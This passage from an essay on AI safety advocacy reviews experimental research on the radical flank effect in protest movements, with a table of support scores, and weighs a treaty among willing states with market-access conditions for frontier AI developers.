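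The debt campaign suggests an answer to the charge that public support is too shallow. A small movement helped win American funding by concentrating on a few key members of Congress, and AI campaigners could do the same with legislators who decide something specific, such as whether testing becomes compulsory. This would work in Washington or London. In Beijing, where campaigners cannot organise voters, the scientists' private channel is probably the only one available.

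### Do radical protesters help moderate groups?

PauseAI's growing rallies have drawn attention without disruptive civil disobedience, which the group does not endorse. Police have arrested members of a smaller group, Stop AI, for blocking the entrance to OpenAI's San Francisco offices.

Research on other movements gives such activists reason to worry about losing public support. Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff found in *The Activist's Dilemma* that extreme protest reduces popular support for the movements that use it. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two more studies in which people judged disruptive climate activists more immoral than moderate ones and supported them less. Press coverage doesn't necessarily help. The Rosa Luxemburg Foundation notes that protests at international meetings in the 1980s and 1990s got ample coverage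 but had little influence on how the movements were portrayed.

Defenders of disruption reply that it can help the cause even if people dislike the protesters, because it makes other groups look reasonable. Sociologists call this the radical flank effect. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg tested it in two online experiments with 2,772 people (*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, 2022).

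Participants read about one campaign group and then about a second, moderate group, whose description was always the same. In the first experiment, on animal rights, the researchers independently varied the tactics and aims of the group that participants read about first. Its members either held peaceful marches and teach-ins, or blocked traffic and threw blood and entrails over meat trucks, and some of them advocated violence. The group wanted either better conditions on farms or an end to all use of animals for food. The second experiment did the same with climate groups. The radical activists in it damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones at employees' cars.

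| Average support | First group peaceful | First group radical |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate animal rights group | 5.01 | 5.25 |
| Moderate climate group (different scale) | 69.3 | 73.2 |
| First animal rights group itself | 3.94 | 2.99 |

Radical tactics increased support for the moderate group only slightly, by about a seventh of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely people's answers varied) in each experiment. People seemed to find the moderate group less extreme by comparison and to identify with it more. In the animal rights experiment, the radicals lost about four times as much support as the moderates gained. Simpson and colleagues found no sign that radical tactics reduced support for the wider cause.

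Radical aims had no significant effect on support for the moderate group in either experiment. This matters for AI because the most ambitious groups have mostly combined radical demands with conventional methods. The experiments give little support to the idea that calling for a ban on superintelligence will make compulsory testing look modest, although they measured the reactions of ordinary people, not of ministers choosing between two proposals.

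The set-up may also have exaggerated the benefit. Participants read about the groups within minutes of each other, which invites comparison. Also, no opponent claimed that the two groups were really one movement, as a company or a hostile newspaper probably would in real life.

Later studies mostly agree that the effect exists but depends on circumstances. In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues used fake newspaper articles about a British campaign for sustainable university catering (485 participants) and an American movement against fracking (455). Radicals again lost support and moderates gained it, but the main effect was the moderates' gain in one experiment and the radicals' loss in the other. *They're going too far*, an Austrian experiment with 1,407 adults, found that moderate climate activists won more support by actively distancing themselves from radicals.

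According to the University of Hamburg's *How (radical) protest affects publics*, a 2025 review of this research by Chamberlain and Madsen found that radical groups can strengthen or weaken moderate ones, and that harm is more likely when the radicals use violence. The article also discusses the Last Generation, climate activists who glued themselves to German roads. News coverage focused on extremism and crime, and the communication researcher Hendrik Meyer thinks their actions had rather negative results.

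None of these experiments concerned AI. The Harvard study is closer in subject, but a before-and-after survey of one event's audience cannot show how the public would react to a blockade. A proper test would repeat Simpson and colleagues' design with one AI group that blocks a data centre and another that lobbies for independent testing. It should add a company spokesperson who blames both groups for the blockade, and survey the same people again a month later.

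Until someone runs it, moderate AI groups have little reason to want a more disruptive flank. If one appears anyway, the Austrian result suggests they should openly disagree with its methods. That would be awkward for broad coalitions like the red lines campaign, whose supporters range from company scientists to PauseAI. These coalitions could reject particular tactics, especially violence, without disowning people who share their aims.

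### A treaty among willing states

The red lines organisers proposed that willing governments go ahead if the UN would not. The nuclear and land mine bans make this the best-tested way to get a strong text. It also faces the most serious objection, because the first members would probably be countries that do not build frontier models. If they restrained their own researchers while American and Chinese companies continued, they could lose influence without making anyone safer.

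Supporters can answer that such a treaty could start with conditions for selling AI services or building data centres in member countries, rather than a ban on members' own research. It could also fund work on verification that Washington and Beijing could use later. A shared rule on market access would apply to American companies even if the American government did not sign. That makes this strategy more promising for AI than it was for nuclear weapons, but only if the members include economies large enough to matter to companies. A treaty signed by 60 countries with small markets might accomplish less than one signed by the European Union and Japan.

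The departures from the Mine Ban Treaty also suggest that members of an AI treaty should decide in advance how they would respond if a country outside it crossed a red line. Otherwise, the first serious violation could become a reason to leave. Members might agree, for example, to meet within days and jointly restrict chips or market access. Such a promise would also give outsiders some reason to hesitate.

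It is unclear whether any government would accept the cost. The Nordic Call asked companies to submit to mandatory testing but set no penalty for refusing. Campaigners could find out how serious governments are before asking them for a treaty. A minister who wants independent testing could, without any other country's consent, stop buying AI systems from developers that do not allow it.
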